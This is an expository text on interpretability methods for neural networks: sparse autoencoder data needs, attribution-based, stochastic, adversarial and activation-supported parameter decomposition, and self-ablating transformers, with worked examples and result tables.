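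Training on less data saves compute but makes individual latents less reliable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed a strict one-to-one matching test rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. They conclude that much less data is often enough, depending on the goal, but that claims about individual features must be explicitly checked for reproducibility. Recording a feature as removed in the masking loop is such a claim, so it needs the same check.

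Evaluation also adds to the computing time. According to Shi and colleagues, a standard set of eight tests takes about 110 minutes for one autoencoder with 16,000 latents on a consumer graphics card. Running these tests after every round of the GPT-2 example would take five years with one feature per round, but 29 hours with 20 per cent per round.

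## Learning importances and masks for all components at once

The masking loop measures how much each feature matters, masks one feature and retrains. Parameter decomposition also measures importance and applies masks, but it does this for all parts of a network in a single training run. It writes the weights as a sum of components and learns which of them the network needs for each input. A mask applies only to the current input, so a component masked for one input stays available for the others.

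Parameter decomposition describes the network's weights without changing them, much as a sparse autoencoder describes the activations, so the neurons remain as polysemantic as before. The flattening and masking procedures instead change the network until its features are separate and, ideally, its neurons are monosemantic.

### Choosing components by attribution

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD lists all the weights of a trained network in one vector θ and trains component vectors P_1 to P_C to add up to it. Each training step works as follows.

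1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to each output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. For each input, add up only the components with the highest attributions. The user chooses their average number per input, k, in advance.
4. Run the network with this sum as its weights and compare the output with the original one.
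5. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of all components. The minimality loss is the difference between the two outputs in step 4. These two losses alone would allow a single component to equal the whole network. The simplicity loss therefore penalises active components whose weight matrices have a high rank, meaning their outputs span many independent directions. It sums the singular values of these matrices, each raised to a power between 0 and 1, because the rank itself has no useful gradient.

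Braun and colleagues first tested APD on the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W belongs to one feature and matters only when that feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one component per column. Standard matrix factorisations can't find it for five features in two dimensions, because they return at most two components for a matrix of rank two. APD found all five components, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, although the recovered columns were about 11 per cent too short. Training was brittle in this small case, and the group had to calculate the attributions differently for APD to work.

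Decomposing the network does not change the features' capacities, which are 2/5 each if the features form a regular pentagon. The masking loop would instead remove three of the five features and give each of the other two its own dimension.

A second network had 50 neurons and learned to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. APD found a component for each input. Braun and colleagues then ablated half the components at a time. The error rose little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but a lot when they ablated any of them. However, some components also contained part of the computation for a second input, so removing them sometimes raised the error unexpectedly. Such mixtures were more common in a network with the 50 neurons spread over two layers.

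### Learned importances and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess k, and gradient attributions can be poor estimates of a component's effect. The paper's method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), addresses all three.

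SPD splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the incoming activations a along the direction V_c and writes the result, V_c · a, along the direction U_c. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but each of its subcomponents needs only 2,000 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can separate features in superposition.

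Each subcomponent also has a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every input. An importance of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent for that input, and 0 means that removing any fraction of it should leave the output unchanged. Measuring importance directly would require far too many ablations, so SPD trains a very small neural network for each subcomponent to predict g_c from V_c · a.

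During training, SPD draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and calculates a mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

It then runs the network with the masked weights W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 gets a mask anywhere between 0 and 1. The training loss has four terms:

- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
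- **Reconstruction** is the difference between the outputs of the masked and the original network.
- **Layerwise reconstruction** is the same difference when only one layer at a time has masked weights.
- **Minimality** is the sum of all g_c^p, for some positive exponent p.

The minimality loss pushes every importance towards 0, while the reconstruction loss alone would allow them all to be 1. Together, the two losses favour an importance near 1 only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

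### One masked forward pass

As an example of a masked pass, suppose an autoencoder has three features whose unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. It has no bias, and its three subcomponents are the three columns of W. The input is (1, 0, 0), so only the first feature is present. If the importances are 1, 0 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, then the masks are 1, 0.3 and 0.8.

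The hidden activation is the first feature's vector. Reading it back with the masked weights gives 1 for the first feature, 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 for the second and 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 for the third. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), the same as without masks. Any other masks on the second and third subcomponents would give the same output.

Suppose the predicted importance of the first subcomponent is 0.2. Its mask becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The autoencoder uses the masked weight twice, so the first output falls to 0.6² = 0.36, with a squared error of 0.41. Training to reduce this error pushes the importance back up.

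SPD has to reproduce the network's actual output, including its mistakes. For the input (1, 0.5, 0), interference reduces the first output to 0.75 and the second to 0. Removing the second subcomponent would change the first output to the correct value of 1, so SPD has to mark this subcomponent as important. In a masking loop that minimises the task loss, the same change would be an improvement.

### Recovering planted components

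The table compares the two methods on the autoencoder. Direction is the average cosine similarity between true columns and their closest matches, and length is the average ratio of recovered to true length. In the last two rows, the autoencoder has an added layer that passes the hidden activations on unchanged.

| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
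| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The extra layer tests for splitting, because a method could describe this simple map with a growing number of narrow pieces. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix but used only five for W and two for the extra layer, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank two.

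APD and SPD give different decompositions of the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the neurons' input weights into one piece per function. APD also split the output weights into 100 pieces, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that work together as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's result is correct and that APD used a poor value of k, but they say they were originally unsure what the correct answer for the output weights was. SPD also decomposed a version with 51 neurons in three layers, while APD had trouble with more than two layers.

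SPD's results still depend on the coefficient of the minimality loss. When it was too small, many subcomponents were active for a single feature. When it was too large, importances that should have been 1 were far lower, and the block of output weights split into too many pieces. The triangle example shows a mild form of this shrinkage. If the importance is 1 − δ, the average squared error is about 4δ²/3. With an exponent of 1 and a coefficient of β, the minimality loss falls by βδ, so the total loss is lowest when δ is about 3β/8. For β = 0.1, the importance settles at about 0.96.

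### From two sentences to a language model

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The same word can matter at one position in a text and not at another, so they added a small attention network that lets each importance depend on the surrounding words. They first decomposed a two-layer model that had learned to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the token after it. The method recovered the expected two steps, with one subcomponent for each of five weight matrices and eleven for the sixth, which has to carry the token's identity.

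They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of their directions in the original weights greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. After the edit for golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous golfer. This shows that the method can find a precise place to edit, but two sentences use very little of the model. With so little data, unused subcomponents can also learn computations that the original network doesn't perform. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by masking random subsets of layers.

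In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters over its general training data. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds two losses to SPD.

In the first addition, an optimiser chooses masks that damage the output as much as possible. Random masks test only the average case and can miss combinations that would damage the output severely. For example, two components may cancel each other out, so the output changes only if one is removed without the other. VPD should count both as important.

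The second addition favours subcomponents that are important on few inputs. A single subcomponent can contain two unrelated computations that never occur together, and the ordinary minimality loss does not favour separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in subcomponents that did one thing when V_c · a was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Two opposite features can share one neuron in a similar way.

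If each importance is either 0 or 1, the new loss is

(1/N) Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c)

where N is the number of token positions in the batch and n_c is the number at which subcomponent c is important. Suppose one subcomponent handles two computations that each occur at 100 of 1,000 positions. Its loss is 0.2 × log₂ 201, or 1.53. Two separate subcomponents would have a total loss of 0.2 × log₂ 101, or 1.33, so training now favours the split. The ordinary minimality loss is 0.2 in both cases.

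VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 internal weight matrices and ended with about 10,000 in use. On average, 205 were important at any one position. The table shows the model's loss when subcomponents with different masks replace the original weights. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights | Loss | Training compute recovered |
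|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

Using only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, which makes the model about as good as it was an eighth of the way through training (last column). The original model stays intact, so these figures measure how well the subcomponents describe it. In the masking loop, a rise in loss means that the model has permanently lost some ability.

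Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the tiny networks that SPD uses to predict importances with one transformer that takes the activations of all layers as input. By our count from its published dimensions, this transformer has more than 480 million weights, about seven times as many as the model they decomposed.

### What the subcomponents look like

Bushnaq and colleagues found that many subcomponents have a recognisable role. For example, one is active on the word "it" and another on "and", "or" and "but". They measured this with an intruder test, in which a language model has to identify the one input in a set that does not activate a given subcomponent. After they discarded importances below 0.1, the subcomponents did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

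A subcomponent can also span several of the model's built-in units, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Several heads in the second layer attended to recent tokens, and a single pair of subcomponents spread over these heads was responsible for much of this behaviour. Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Examining one head at a time would have split this computation into several partial copies.

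VPD appears to avoid the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. When the number of available subcomponents ranged from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the latents they received. This is because the masks discourage splitting. Suppose a subcomponent responds equally to cats and dogs, and training replaces it with a "cat" copy and a "dog" copy that both still read the same direction. On a picture of a cat, a mask of 0.5 on the supposedly unimportant dog copy would make the output 1.5 times its correct size.

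The accuracy comparison with transcoders is less clear. VPD reproduced the model's predictions better at every level of sparsity, but it trains on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders trained on each layer's output. When all methods had the same training objective, VPD no longer led consistently, though it still held up better than the transcoders when training and evaluation used different objectives.

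To test whether the decomposition is useful, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, changing its write direction so that the model would complete the emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA, a conventional fine-tuning method, had smaller side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, LoRA had smaller side effects on nearby text and larger ones elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents.

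### How much masking a description should survive

A decomposition can reproduce every output and still reveal nothing about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues give the extreme example of a lookup table, in which each training input has its own component that produces the right output for that input alone. They therefore require that unimportant components be removable in any combination, fully or partly. The lookup table fails this test because it gives wrong outputs when components made for other inputs are switched on.

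VPD itself only partly meets this standard. The group used an optimiser to search for harmful masks on unimportant subcomponents and measured the KL divergence, which is zero if the masked and original models predict the same probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore destroy the model's predictions.

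The problem also affects explanations of single predictions. In one example, where the model has to close an angled bracket, 14 subcomponents were enough for the correct prediction when the masks equalled the importances, but failed completely when an optimiser chose the masks. Such a small set can show the main path of a computation and still omit much of what the computation depends on.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict for networks with superposition. Suppose 100 unused computations each add interference to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. These sum to zero, but masking all the negative ones leaves 0.5. They therefore make the optimiser use the same masks for every input in a batch, so that it can't tailor them to the noise on one input. They suggest requiring only that the description hold under ablations somebody might realistically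 make, but they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

They also concede that they have no general measure of simplicity. A rank-one subcomponent can still take part in a complicated computation once its output passes through the next nonlinear layer. Their diagrams of how subcomponents influence each other show the flow of information, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone.

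### More than one valid decomposition

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) object that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one the network uses. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, suppose the network computes 3a from two copies of a, each with a weight of 1.5. One subcomponent could read both copies with these weights, or one could read only the first copy with a weight of 3 while another reads the two copies with weights of −1.5 and 1.5.

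Both decompositions add up to the original weights. The last subcomponent always outputs zero because the copies are equal, so its importance is 0 and masking it changes nothing. Each decomposition has one important subcomponent per input, and VPD's reconstruction and minimality losses are the same for both. Only inputs on which the two copies differ could distinguish the decompositions.

Cao and colleagues use the network's activations as an additional constraint. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse autoencoder and a set of weight components together. Each latent controls one component, which is on only when the latent is active. Training requires the latents to reconstruct the activations and the active components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix. The training signal comes directly from that matrix, so it doesn't pass through all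 the later layers.

This allowed them to work on larger models, up to the 8 billion parameters of Qwen-3-8B. However, they decomposed only one weight matrix in each of three models, whereas VPD covered all the internal matrices of a small model. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, ASPD scored 0.62 on the intruder test and VPD scored 0.20, the score expected from guessing. The inputs that activated two different components overlapped by 3 per cent for ASPD and 44 per cent for VPD. Adding the local training signal to VPD improved its results, but ASPD still did better.

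The comparison shows that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, at least as Cao and colleagues trained it, but it doesn't show that ASPD's components are closer to the network's real computation. ASPD leaves out the losses that make components add up to the original weights and survive independent ablation, because these had mixed or negative effects in the group's tests. Without those losses, the argument against lookup tables and splitting no longer applies. Shi and colleagues likewise distinguish between describing when a feature is active and explaining what the network does with it, and the intruder test supports only claims about when a feature is active.

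### Self-ablation during training

Self-ablation also learns masks for many units at once, but it changes the network. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch with added gates that switch off most neurons and attention units for each input. The finished models run without the gates.

1. For each input, the gating weights give every unit a score. In the local version, each block of the model calculates its own scores. In the global version, a first pass through the whole model determines the scores for all blocks.
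2. The k units with the highest scores stay on, and the gates set the others to zero.
3. The model predicts the next token both with and without the gates. The training loss is the sum of the two prediction losses.
4. Training adjusts the gates and the ordinary weights together.

Choosing the top k has no useful gradient, so the backward pass replaces the on-off masks with smooth weights. If x_i is the score of unit i, its weight is proportional to e^(x_i/T), where T is the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one. For scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0 with k = 2, T = 1. The forward pass keeps the first two units, while the smooth weights are 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01. The backward pass therefore gives the first unit much more weight than the second, although both are fully on in the forward pass.

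Ferrao and colleagues used a model with about 3 million parameters and a dataset of simple children's stories. They measured the size of the circuit that identifies who received an object and the number of active latents that a sparse autoencoder needed to describe one layer. The table shows the local version.

| Units kept on (k) | Connections in the circuit | Active latents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
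| No gates | 79 | 7.2 | 5.73 |
| 8 | 36 | 5.0 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 30 | 4.0 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 54 | 4.9 | 6.55 |
| 1 | 36 | 5.3 | 6.58 |

The global version gave circuits of 30 to 70 connections and perplexities of 6.49 to 6.97. Across both versions, perplexity rose by 13 to 22 per cent, an increase of 0.12 to 0.20 in cross-entropy. All the gated models had smaller circuits than the ordinary one, but stricter gates didn't consistently shrink them further. In the local version, for example, the circuit was the same size for k = 1 as for k = 8.

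The evidence about individual neurons comes from one model, the global version with k = 2. Its neurons had an average automated interpretability score of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. Neurons in the last four layers responded to between three and six types of token instead of seven or eight. These are modest signs of specialisation, but the group did not test whether each neuron represents a single feature. Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron can be polysemantic even if it is the only one active.

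The gated models were also less sparse by the paper's measure, a normalised sum of the sizes of their weights, which rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that specialisation matters more for interpretability than overall sparsity. They caution that their stories are much simpler than ordinary language and that larger models may behave differently. They also propose adding the gates while fine-tuning an existing model, which would be closer to the flattening procedure, but have not tried it.
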